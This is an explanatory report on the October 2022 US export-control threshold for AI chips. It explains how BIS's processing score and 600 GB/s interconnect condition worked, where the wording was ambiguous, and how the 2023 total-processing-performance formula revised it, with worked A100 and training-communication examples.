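# The October 2022 performance threshold for US export controls on AI chips

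## What the rule controlled and what a stranger needs to know about AI chips

From 21 October 2022, a new US rule required a licence to send China any computer chip that met both of two conditions. The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, was at least 4,800. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls. BIS released it on 7 October and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 13 October. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and the work of Americans in Chinese chip factories.

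### Arithmetic inside an AI chip

A laptop's central processing unit (CPU) handles varied instructions, largely one after another. An accelerator gives up some of that flexibility to do many similar calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Another is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which was built for neural networks from the start. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that such chips are tens to thousands of times as fast and efficient as CPUs on AI work.

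The advantage is so large because neural networks repeat the same simple step many times. A network consists of layers, each with a table of numbers called weights. To produce one output, a layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. It does this for thousands of outputs, usually for many examples at once, which amounts to multiplying one table of numbers by another, an operation called matrix multiplication. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". Networks also contain other steps, such as rescaling a layer's outputs, but these involve little arithmetic.

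One multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. If B examples, each a list of D numbers, pass through a layer with F outputs, the layer needs about 2 × B × D × F operations. The *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, includes a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes 512 examples. That layer needs roughly 4.3 billion operations. NVIDIA's A100, a data-center GPU, has a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed it would finish the layer in about 14 millionths of a second.

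Engineers write that rate as 312 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), or as 312 teraFLOPS when the numbers are floating-point, meaning that the point can move to suit very large or very small values. The figure follows from the A100's design. The chip has 108 processing blocks, each of which completes 1,024 multiply-and-add steps (2,048 operations) per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. The result is a theoretical maximum. Austin and colleagues note in How To Scale Your Model that the A100's successor, the H100, usually reaches only 80 to 85 percent of its claimed peak.

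### Why short numbers are enough

Bit length is the number of binary digits, zeros and ones, that a chip uses to represent a number. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and sixteen bits 65,536. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip can process more of them in the same time. The A100 performs 156 trillion operations per second in a format that occupies 32 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits. Google's TPU v5e performs 197 trillion at 16 bits and about twice that at 8. Because halving the length doubles the speed in both cases, multiplying speed by length, as the rule does, puts a chip's different modes on a common scale.

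Neural networks tolerate this coarseness fairly well because each output is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, so no single product matters much and the rounding errors partly cancel. In training, however, very small values can round down to zero, and large sums can exceed the largest number the format can represent. Lockwood's *LLM training* explains that GPUs guard against this by multiplying 16-bit numbers and keeping the running total in 32 bits.

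Physical simulation tolerates less imprecision than AI does, because a small error early in a calculation can grow with every later step, so people who simulate weapons or weather usually work with 64-bit numbers. The October 2022 rule has a separate threshold for supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. The chip threshold instead uses whichever number length gives the chip its highest score, which on an AI chip may well be 16 or 8 bits.

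### Memory, links, training and inference

A processor gets the numbers it works on by two routes. Most come from the chip's own memory, which in a data-center accelerator sits in the same package. An A100 has up to 80 gigabytes of this memory and can read it at about 2,000 gigabytes per second, a rate called the memory bandwidth. The rest come over links to neighbouring chips, and these links are generally much slower. How To Scale Your Model gives a worked example in which two TPUs exchange 45 gigabytes per second in each direction. Developers of large models depend on these links because they must spread the work over many chips, which keep sending one another partial results. That is why the rule has a data-transfer condition. BIS excluded traffic with "volatile memories" from the count. Volatile memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the accelerator's own working memory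 is of this type, so memory bandwidth played no part in the 2022 test.

But a chip's actual speed often depends on how fast it can fetch data from memory. NVIDIA's guide gives the example of the V100, an older GPU that can do 125 trillion operations per second and fetch about 900 billion bytes per second from memory. To use all of its arithmetic capacity, it must perform around 139 operations on each byte it fetches. The layer described above, with its 512 examples, requires 315 operations per byte, so arithmetic limits the speed. With a single example, the layer needs only about one operation per byte, because the chip has to fetch the same table of weights but uses each weight just once. More than 99 percent of the V100's arithmetic capacity would then go unused.

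AI chips do two jobs, training and inference, and peak arithmetic speed is a better guide to a chip's performance in training than in inference. Training is how developers find a model's weights. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides it into three steps: the model processes some examples, the software works out how each weight contributed to the error, and then it adjusts the weights. Developers repeat this cycle over enormous amounts of data, in large batches, so training tends to make heavy use of a chip's arithmetic. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A chatbot produces its answer a fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every fragment. Memory bandwidth is therefore likely to limit the speed of inference unless the operator groups many users' requests together.

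Many AI chips can be used both to train models and to run them (inference), as the *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) confirms for accelerators on the market. In 2020 CSET could still sort the types roughly, with GPUs mostly for training and reprogrammable chips mostly for inference. The control-list entry that BIS wrote makes no distinction between them, so a chip above the threshold needed a licence whether the Chinese buyer meant to train a model or run one.

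### A control-list entry and what follows from it

The Commerce Control List is the US catalogue of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), every item has a classification number, a technical description and a stated reason for control, and the reason helps determine which destinations need a licence. The October 2022 rule added the number 3A090 for advanced computing chips. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods.

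BIS's main stated reason for controlling chips under 3A090 was "regional stability", which for this entry applied only to China, including Hong Kong. BIS extended the rule to Macau in January 2023. An anti-terrorism control also required licences for Iran, Syria and North Korea, but a company could ship the same chip to Germany or India without a licence under 3A090.

A licence requirement means that the exporter must apply to BIS before shipping, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application. For 3A090 the review began from a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse unless they found good reason to approve. Kendler (2022), the BIS official responsible for export licensing, said in a briefing (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*) that reviewers would consider non-commercial uses, the risk of diversion to the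 military, and whether the buyer could get a similar item from another country. BIS expected about 1,600 additional applications a year under the new chip and computer entries.

Kendler told exporters that American and allied companies' facilities in China would get case-by-case review under all the new controls. But the rule grants this only for "semiconductor manufacturing items", which would leave an American firm's data center in Shanghai facing the presumption of denial. BIS softened that presumption in October 2023, when, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it clarified that the presumption allowed for individual consideration and approval.

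Buyers usually buy AI chips on a circuit board or in a complete server, so exporters could easily have avoided a control on chips alone by shipping them already installed. BIS therefore added a companion entry, 4A090, for computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip above the 3A090 limit. One such chip was enough to bring an entire server under the licence requirement. A product that met the performance figures needed the licence even if it already had a different classification, for example because it performed encryption.

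Chips below the threshold could still need a licence. Another part of the rule required one if the exporter knew the chip would go into a Chinese supercomputer. Exporters also needed one to sell to any of the 28 Chinese organisations whose restrictions BIS tightened on the same day, including the national supercomputing centres and the surveillance-camera maker Dahua. For sales to ordinary commercial buyers in China, though, the threshold determined whether a chip needed a licence.

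### The stated purpose, and the choice of a number

The official case for the rule was mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decision-making, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited weapons design, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the use of AI surveillance tools to track citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The case for requiring a licence even for a sale to a Chinese shopping site rests on what Washington calls military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research and industry. If the US government cannot tell which buyers will pass chips on to the army, it has reason to restrict the chips for the whole country.

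The controls also had a broader aim than the military one. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had said in September 2022 that the United States should no longer be content with a relative advantage in key technologies. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) records that BIS repeated his phrase at its briefing, saying the goal was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". That goal goes beyond keeping particular weapons out of Chinese hands and makes general computing capacity itself a target.

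One exporter asked what parameters of AI the government had considered. Kendler answered that the controls rested on "the technical parameters of the chip" and were not tied to a definition of artificial intelligence. BIS therefore did not need to define AI. A definition would have been hard to write and harder to enforce, since a customs officer can look up a chip's data sheet but cannot see what software a buyer will run. But the threshold works only as well as its figures reflect a chip's usefulness for AI. It would have required a licence for a chip with some unrelated purpose that met both conditions, but not for a very good AI chip that missed one of them.

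BIS could instead have listed products by name. The letters that NVIDIA and its competitor AMD received in August 2022 came close to doing that, but a questioner at the briefing observed that computer manufacturers had received none. A numerical threshold applies to every company and to products that do not exist yet. The note to 3A090 covers GPUs, TPUs, reprogrammable chips and custom designs, and the technical definitions extend to processors that calculate with light or analog signals. Covering future products is in some tension with Kendler's assurance that BIS had crafted the measures to apply only to the most advanced chips "that exist today". A fixed threshold would catch more and more of the market as ordinary chips grew faster. Designers also knew exactly what performance level to stay below.

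The threshold also applied to some chips made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under US law if its makers used certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment derives from them. This mattered for Chinese chip designers. CSET had found in 2020 that they depended on American design software and sent their designs to factories outside China for manufacture. After October 2022, a Chinese company whose chip met the threshold would need a US licence to bring it home from such a factory. If the company had used the American software to create the production design, it would also need a licence to send that design out of China.

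## How the processing score is calculated

A chip meets the processing half of the threshold if its TOPS (trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the bit length of each operation is 4,800 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two examples in the rule: 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits, and 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. Kendler summarized the limit for exporters as "300 TOPS at 16 bits". A chip also reaches 4,800 with 150 TOPS at 32 bits or 75 TOPS at 64 bits.

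Finding the two numbers is harder than multiplying them. BIS used four sub-paragraphs and five technical notes to explain how, but for some chips the text still allowed answers that differed by a factor of two or more.

### The circuits that count

The first sub-paragraph, 3A090.a.1, covers "digital processor units executing machine instructions". These processors, which include CPUs and GPUs, carry out instructions supplied by software. The exporter multiplies speed by bit length for these processors and adds up the results over the whole chip.

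Some AI chips also do arithmetic in circuits that follow no instructions of their own. Data flows in, the circuit multiplies it by stored weights, and results flow out. BIS called such a circuit a "primitive computational unit" and covered it in 3A090.a.2. Under its broad definition, a unit needs at least one input and one output, and it may have any number of adjustable weights, including none. BIS's examples include ordinary multiply-accumulate units, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, and circuits that compute with light, electron spin, or memristors (components that store a value as electrical resistance). To prevent double counting, BIS excluded any unit whose work already counts under a.1. The matrix-multiplying blocks in NVIDIA's A100 act on instructions from software, so an exporter counts them only under a.1.

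Analog circuits have no bit length in the usual sense because they represent a number as a voltage, a current or a brightness. Multi-level circuits, a related case, store one of several levels in a cell where a digital memory would store a 0 or a 1. In 3A090.a.3, BIS fixed the multiplier for both at 8, so an analog unit needs 600 TOPS to reach the threshold, the same as an 8-bit digital unit. BIS gave no reason for the choice, which penalizes low-precision designs. A cell with 16 levels holds as much information as 4 bits, but a unit built from such cells scores twice as much as a 4-bit digital unit of the same speed.

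The last sub-paragraph, a.4, adds together the scores for the three kinds of circuit. For example, a chip might have instruction-driven processors that reach 100 TOPS at 16 bits (a score of 1,600), a fixed digital array that reaches 250 TOPS at 8 bits (2,000), and an analog array that reaches 150 TOPS (1,200). Each score is well below the threshold, but the total is exactly 4,800, so the chip meets the condition. Without a.4, a designer could have stayed below the threshold by dividing the arithmetic among different kinds of circuit.

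### Peak speed from the brochure

The speed in the formula is the theoretical maximum, with every part of the chip at work. This maximum depends only on the chip, while the speed a real program reaches also depends on the software and the skill of the people who write it. BIS told exporters to assume the highest rate the manufacturer claims "in a manual or brochure", so an official can work out most scores from a public document without testing the chip. A chip advertised at 305 TOPS at 16 bits is therefore above the threshold even if the company's own engineers never measure more than 290.

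A company that designs chips for its own data centers may not publish a brochure, in which case it has to calculate a chip's peak performance from the number of arithmetic circuits and the clock speed.

The instructions to use the theoretical maximum and to use the brochure figure can also conflict. GPUs usually have general-purpose arithmetic units beside their matrix blocks, and manufacturers list the speed of each separately. Suppose a chip's matrix blocks score 4,500 and its general-purpose units score 500. The highest figure in the brochure gives a score of 4,500, which is below the limit. But BIS defined the maximum as the rate when "all processing elements are operating simultaneously", which gives 5,000 and puts the chip over the limit.

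### Why quoting another precision does not help

Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, with a different speed at each. BIS requires exporters to use the bit length that gives the highest score, though the choice makes little difference for the A100.

| Number format on the A100 | TOPS | Bit length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
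| 32-bit (TF32) | 156 | 32 | 4,992 |
| 64-bit floating point | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |

Three of the four formats give the same score, 4 percent above the threshold. The way a chip multiplies helps explain why these scores match.

A multiplier circuit does long multiplication in binary. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 single-digit products, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 256. The circuitry of one 16-bit multiplier is therefore roughly enough for four 8-bit multipliers, so one might expect a chip to run four times as fast when the bit length halves.

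Halving the length of the numbers a chip multiplies tends to double its speed rather than quadrupling it, so the product of speed and length stays about the same. The wires and small memories that supply the multiplier have a fixed width, so a path that can deliver sixteen 16-bit numbers per clock tick can deliver thirty-two 8-bit numbers. The circuits that add up the products also do not shrink in proportion, because the running total usually stays at 32 bits.

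Lengthening only one of the two numbers has a similar effect. *what does 8x8 macs mean previous answer challenged*, a thread on a forum run by the chip designer Arm, discusses a unit that completes 256 multiplications per tick when both numbers have 8 bits, and 128 when one of them has 16. BIS counted the bit length of the longer number, so the unit contributes the same amount to the score in either mode, because 256 × 8 and 128 × 16 both equal 2,048.

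The pattern does not hold at 64 bits. A floating-point number consists of a sign, some significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Multiplying the significant digits is the most demanding part of the work. The standard 16-bit format has 11 of them and the 64-bit format has 53, so long multiplication takes 2,809 single-digit products instead of 121, about 23 times as many. NVIDIA gave the A100 enough circuitry for this to run 64-bit operations at one sixteenth of its 16-bit speed. Because the numbers are four times as long, its 64-bit score is a quarter of its 16-bit score.

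The bit length of TF32, the A100's 32-bit format for neural networks, is less clear. Each number takes up 32 bits, but the chip uses only 19 of them, with the same 11 significant bits as the 16-bit format. The choice between 32 and 19 doesn't change the A100's overall score, which is the highest across its formats, because the 16-bit mode scores 4,992 either way. An exporter could argue that the true bit length is 19, but that would only bring the TF32 score to 2,964.

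In the same rule, BIS created a second entry for less powerful chips, 3A991.p, which matters mainly for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea. It counts plain TOPS, without the bit length, and its limit is 8. The A100 reaches 312 or 624 TOPS depending on the format. Both figures are far above 8, but a limit of 400 would cover the A100 in one format and not in the other.

The score is constant across formats only because of how chips are usually designed. If a company built a chip that ran four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, its 8-bit score would be twice its 16-bit score. BIS's instruction to take the highest result covers this case too, so a manufacturer can lower the score only by making the chip slower in its highest-scoring format.

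### Dense and sparse figures

Manufacturers often advertise two speeds for the same format, and the higher one does not count toward the score. Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that developers can set them to zero with little loss of accuracy. The A100 and the H100 can skip these zeros if there are two in every group of four weights. Since the chip then does half the multiplications, NVIDIA advertises twice the speed "with sparsity". A table of numbers without that pattern is called dense, and the chip processes it at the ordinary speed. In the fifth technical note, BIS told exporters to use the dense rate for any chip that can process both sparse and dense tables, which overrides the instruction to use the highest figure in the brochure.

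The score is easy to miscalculate because the same number can be both a dense and a sparse rate. On the A100, 624 is the dense rate at 8 bits and the sparse rate at 16 bits. The correct score is 624 times 8, or 4,992. Multiplying the sparse rate by 16 gives 9,984, which is double the correct score.

People can also make the opposite mistake and halve a figure that is already the dense rate. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense tables and about 1,979 trillion with sparsity. Its score uses the dense rate, so it is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, published after BIS revised the rule in 2023, mistook 989 for the sparse figure, halved it and arrived at a score of 7,912. For the other chips, the article used the dense rates without halving them.

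The error doesn't affect whether the H100 meets the threshold, since both results are far above 4,800. It would matter for a chip near the threshold, such as the A100, whose score would fall to 2,496 with the same unnecessary halving. The H100's speed also matters outside the export rule, because people now use the chip as a unit of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on keeping more than 16 "H100-equivalents" together outside monitored facilities. If regulators defined that unit by peak speed and started from the halved figure, they would halve the allowance for every other chip.

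### Where the wording allowed more than one answer

The formula counts operations, but BIS did not define an operation. Chip makers conventionally count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. An engineer could just as reasonably count them as one, since the circuit does both in a single step. The A100 would then perform 156 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and score 2,496. In practice, the rule's reference to manufacturers' brochures removed most of the doubt, because the brochures follow the convention. But this was a weak basis for a legal limit, since nothing in the rule required manufacturers to count that way.

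BIS's long list of operations that count includes arithmetic on integers and floating-point numbers, as well as "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations", in which a chip compares or rearranges individual binary digits. These bit-level operations have little to do with neural networks, but the chip in a network switch performs them constantly, for instance when it reads the address on a packet of data to decide where to send it. A fast switch chip also moves a lot of data on and off the chip, so it might meet both parts of the threshold even if it is useless for AI.

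Bit length caused a more serious problem. BIS defined it as the highest bit length of any input or output of the operation. Chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits. If the 16-bit inputs set the bit length, such a chip running at 200 teraFLOPS scores 3,200 and needs no licence under 3A090. If the 32-bit total sets it, as the definition literally requires, the chip scores 6,400 and meets the condition. An exporter could also count the chip's 100 trillion multiplications per second at 16 bits and its 100 trillion additions per second at 32 bits, which gives 1,600 plus 3,200, exactly the threshold of 4,800.

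BIS's examples support the lower reading. Under the literal definition, any chip that keeps 32-bit totals would reach the threshold at 150 TOPS, even with 8-bit inputs. BIS would then have had little reason to say that a chip meets the threshold at 600 TOPS for 8 bits and 300 TOPS for 16 bits. The A100 would also score 9,984 instead of 4,992. Most people in the industry could probably have guessed what BIS meant, but a company deciding whether to ship a 200-teraFLOPS chip to China had to weigh an example against a definition in the same technical note.

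For the circuits covered by a.2, BIS wrote that a unit performs 2N−1 operations each time it updates an output based on N inputs, and that each adjustable weight in the unit counts as an input. Suppose a circuit multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds up the products. It performs four multiplications and three additions, or seven operations. The formula would give this standard count for a weighted sum if N were 4, but counting the weights makes N 8, and the result is 15. For longer sums, the result approaches twice the true number.

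The discrepancy is larger still for a single multiply-accumulate unit, which takes in a number, a weight and the running total. A data sheet would count two operations per step. Under the 2N−1 rule, counting only the number and the weight gives N = 2 and three operations, while including the running total gives N = 3 and five operations. A chip with fixed circuits that complete 60 trillion steps per second at 16 bits could therefore score 1,920, 2,880 or 4,800. The instruction to use the manufacturer's figure points to 1,920, but it is hard to see what the 2N−1 rule was for if that figure always prevailed. The question would not have arisen for a GPU with the same arithmetic capacity, because a GPU executes instructions and falls under a.1.

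Field-programmable chips are hard to score for a different reason. Each is a large grid of simple logic that customers configure after buying the chip. One customer may turn it into thousands of small multipliers and another into a filter for network traffic. The chip has no processing speed until someone loads a design, and its theoretical maximum depends on how well an engineer could arrange the grid and at what bit length. BIS named these chips among those that 3A090 covers, but did not explain how to score them.

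### The comments and the new formula

Exporters raised such questions from the start. At the October 2022 briefing, one asked for a technical contact at BIS who could clarify terms the rule left undefined. Kendler told people with these questions to submit them as comments on the rule. Later that month, BIS published its first answers in *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), which explained what counts as a chip factory, among other things, but did not clarify the score.

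BIS wrote the rule quickly, which may explain some of the loose wording. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents almost the whole US chip industry by revenue, did not discuss the calculation in its comments. It did complain that, as it understood events, BIS had consulted its technical advisory committees under a "highly irregular and compressed timeframe", too short for them to be of much use. BIS replied that it had consulted them but that the security concerns required quick action, and that it had invited comments after publication to deal with unintended effects.

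The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant comments and answered them in October 2023, when it published a revised rule. BIS (2023) summarized four comments about the score. One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry used the word inconsistently. Another found the calculations in 3A090 unclear and asked for a formula. BIS agreed with both. It also acknowledged that there were several ways to calculate TOPS and that its technical notes had not been adequate to ensure a consistent reading.

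A third commenter worried that "bitwise operations" could cover any kind of data processing, and asked how to classify a component for a router or switch that met the limits. BIS answered that it had never intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment or to parts designed for it. This helped makers of network equipment, but it did not change the meaning of "operation".

The fourth comment concerned programmable chips. The commenter asked for a practical manual and suggested that BIS borrow measures from older entries on the control list. One such entry, 3A991.d, sorts programmable chips by their number of input and output connections, which are easy to count. BIS considered a guide for practitioners but decided with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee that simplifying the calculation would be better.

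The result was a new measure, total processing performance (TPP), which took effect on 17 November 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. BIS wrote this computation as D = A × B + C, where the chip multiplies A by B and adds the running total C to get the new total D. Other operations, such as comparing bits, rearranging bits or addition on its own, don't count toward the score, so a switch chip that does no multiply-accumulate work has a TPP of zero. BIS made the same change to the 8-TOPS limit for less powerful chips.

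The 2 in the formula codifies the industry's convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The A100 completes 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits, so its score is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as under the old measure. Because the two measures agree wherever exporters had used data-sheet figures, BIS could keep the threshold at 4,800, and its examples of 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 TOPS at 16 bits still hold.

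Bit length now means the larger bit length of the two inputs to the multiplication, A and B. If A has 16 bits and B has 8, the bit length is 16. The length of the running total, C or D, is irrelevant, so the 200-teraFLOPS chip with 16-bit inputs and 32-bit totals scores 2 × 100 × 16, or 3,200.

BIS also removed the 2N−1 rule and the separate treatment of primitive computational units. A circuit that multiplies four inputs by four weights now counts as eight operations, two for each of its four multiply-accumulates. A strict count would be seven, because there is nothing to add the first product to. The chip with 60 trillion fixed-circuit steps per second scores 1,920, the same as a GPU of that speed. Analog circuits are no longer covered, because the new entry applies only to chips with "digital processing units". BIS did not comment on the omission.

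Much of the old method is unchanged. Exporters still use the theoretical peak, the manufacturer's highest claim, the dense rate and the format with the highest score, and they still add together the scores of all the processing units on a chip. BIS deleted the phrase about all elements operating simultaneously but wrote out the sum as TPP1 + TPP2 and so on. On a plain reading, the imagined chip with matrix blocks at 4,500 and general-purpose units at 500 would therefore score 5,000.

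A commenter had asked about programmable chips, and BIS replied that the rewritten entry addressed the problem. Exporters of these chips now know to count multiply-accumulates. But the number a chip can perform still depends on the design the customer loads, and if the chip's maker advertises no figure, the formula does not specify which design to assume.

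## The second condition: how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips

3A090 covered a chip only if it had a score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security joined the two conditions with the words "and any of the following". A chip with a score of 20,000 but a transfer rate of 590 gigabytes per second therefore needed no licence under 3A090, and neither did a chip with a score of 4,700 and a transfer rate of 2,000 gigabytes per second.

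BIS made the entry for less powerful chips, 3A991.p, much easier to meet. A chip falls under it if it reaches either 8 TOPS or a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second.

### What counts toward the 600

The condition covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the transfer rate. If a manufacturer slows a chip's links with a software setting that a customer could reverse, the chip still meets the condition. If the manufacturer permanently disables some of the links, only the remaining links count toward the chip's rate, because no one can restore the others by programming.

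The rate is an "aggregate" over all inputs and outputs, so the exporter adds up the rates of the chip's connections. It is also "bidirectional", so traffic both into and out of the chip counts. A link that carries 25 gigabytes per second each way adds 50 gigabytes per second to the total.

NVIDIA's A100 has two kinds of connection that count toward this condition, NVLink and PCI Express (PCIe). NVLink is NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and the A100 has twelve of these links, each carrying 25 gigabytes per second in each direction. PCIe is a general-purpose connection that joins the GPU to the server's CPU and, through the CPU or a switch, to the network.

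| A100 connection | Each way (GB/s) | Both ways (GB/s) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 300 | 600 | Yes |
| PCIe | about 32 | about 64 | Yes |
| The chip's own memory | – | about 2,000 | No |
| Total for the rule | about 332 | about 664 | |

NVLink alone brings the A100 exactly to the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. That would meet the threshold in 3A090, which covers chips at 600 "or more", but not the one in 4A090, the companion entry for computers, which covers machines with a chip that "exceeds" the limit. Including PCIe puts the A100 above 600, so it meets both thresholds. To stay below the limit, a chip with the same PCIe connection has to keep its other links under about 536 gigabytes per second.

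BIS excluded transfers to and from volatile memory chips. If it had counted them, many gaming cards would have met the condition without any link to another GPU, because they read their own memory at more than 600 gigabytes per second. The exclusion covers only those transfers, so a GPU's link to the CPU counts even when the GPU uses it to fetch data from the server's main memory.

### What chips send one another during training

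*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the assumption behind the 2022 controls as a simple equation in which performance equals quality times quantity. The processing score measures the quality of one chip, and the transfer rate roughly indicates how well a buyer can combine many chips into one machine.

Developers divide the work of training among chips in three main ways, and each produces different traffic between them. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works out the traffic for a small language model with 12 layers and about 128 million weights, trained on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers.

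In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. Each chip computes its own gradient, a list of how a change in each weight would affect the error. The chips have to combine their gradients before they adjust the weights, or their copies of the model would no longer match. A gradient has one number per weight, so it takes up 256 megabytes in the example. The chips combine their gradients only once per update, after each has processed 64 sequences of text.

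In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a group of consecutive layers. Splitting GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 96 layers, across eight chips would put 12 layers on each. Each chip sends the outputs of its last layer, called activations, to the next chip, which later sends back the corresponding gradients. In the small model, neighboring chips exchange about 50 megabytes in each direction for a batch of 32 sequences. The traffic is light, but the next chip cannot start on a batch until the activations arrive. Developers therefore split the batch into smaller pieces so that the chips spend less time idle.

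In tensor parallelism, several chips split the work of each layer. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains how this works for the transformer, the standard design for language models. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which relates the words of a text to one another, and a second block that multiplies by two tables of weights in turn. In the second block, each chip takes some columns of the first table and the matching rows of the second. It can do both multiplications without data from the other chips, but it gets only a partial sum for every output. In an operation called an all-reduce, the chips then add their partial sums together and each receives the total, which it needs before it can go on.

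The attention block also ends with an all-reduce, so each layer needs two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Developers who save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them need six per layer, according to *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024). In the small model, each all-reduce covers 50 megabytes, and one occurs every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass.

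Tensor parallelism therefore depends most on fast links. Avesani and colleagues note that developers usually keep it among chips in the same server and use the other two methods between servers, where connections are slower. This practice limits what the 600-gigabyte condition could achieve. NVLink, which connects GPUs inside one server, provides nearly all of the A100's 600 gigabytes per second. Traffic between servers leaves through PCIe, so a manufacturer that slowed NVLink to get below the limit would not slow that traffic.

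### A worked example: eight chips sharing one layer

How much a slower link delays the work depends on how long the transfers take compared with the arithmetic. In one example, eight chips share a transformer layer with a width of 12,288, the same as GPT-3's. This means the layer represents each token (a word or fragment of a word) by 12,288 numbers. The chips process 2,048 tokens at 16 bits, and each achieves 156 teraFLOPS, half the A100's peak.

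The activations take up 2,048 × 12,288 × 2 bytes, or about 50 megabytes. The simplest all-reduce would have every chip send all of its partial sums to the seven others, 352 megabytes in total from each. The usual method is a ring. The chips cut the 50 megabytes into eight pieces and pass them around a circle, adding as they go, until after seven steps each chip holds the finished total for one piece. Seven more steps carry the finished pieces to everyone. Each chip sends 14 pieces of 6.3 megabytes:

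2 × (8 − 1)/8 × 50.3 MB ≈ 88 MB

The forward pass has two of these, so each chip sends 176 megabytes. Every chip sends and receives at once, so the transfer time depends on the speed in one direction. The rule adds both directions together, so a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second means 300 each way.

A standard transformer layer with a width of 12,288 has about 12 × 12,288², or 1.8 billion, weights. Processing each token takes two operations per weight, so 2,048 tokens take 7.4 trillion operations. Eight chips running at 156 teraFLOPS each finish these in about 6 milliseconds.

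| Link speed each way | Two all-reduces | With arithmetic | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GB/s | 0.59 ms | 6.5 ms | – |
| 200 GB/s | 0.88 ms | 6.8 ms | roughly 5% |
| 32 GB/s (PCIe only) | 5.5 ms | 11.5 ms | about 75% |

Cutting link bandwidth by a third makes this layer roughly 5 percent slower. The backward pass involves about twice as much arithmetic for the same number of all-reduces, so the slowdown over a whole training step is nearer 3 percent. Removing NVLink altogether slows the layer much more, and the last row understates that slowdown because it assumes that PCIe runs at full speed throughout. The comparison suggests that the transfer rate does separate chips with fast links from chips without them, but that it matters much less whether a chip with fast links falls just above or just below 600.

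The table assumes that the chips do nothing while they wait for transfers. If the software splits the batch in two, the chips can calculate one half while the other half's partial sums are in transit, and most of the 5 percent loss may disappear. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) notes that the network itself can also cut the bandwidth an all-reduce requires by about half. If the switch adds up the partial sums, each chip in the example sends 50 megabytes instead of 88, and the loss from the slower link falls below 3 percent.

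A narrower layer spends a larger share of its time on transfers, because arithmetic grows with the square of the layer's width while traffic grows only in proportion to it. At a width of 4,096, the slower link slows the work by about 11 percent. The slowdown is about the same at the original width if each chip calculates three times as fast, so a given link becomes more of a handicap as chips improve.

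Batch size has little effect on how much a slow link slows tensor parallelism, because doubling the number of tokens doubles both the arithmetic and the traffic. Very small batches are an exception because each message has a fixed delay, which is then large relative to the work. In data parallelism, the gradient is the same size however many examples went into it, so a larger batch reduces the share of time lost to a slow link.

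Mixture-of-experts models could change the answer most. Each of their layers contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. This reduces the arithmetic, but tokens have to be sent to the chips that hold their experts, and the results have to be sent back. If such a design halved the arithmetic in the example and doubled the traffic, the slower link would cause a slowdown of about 14 percent.

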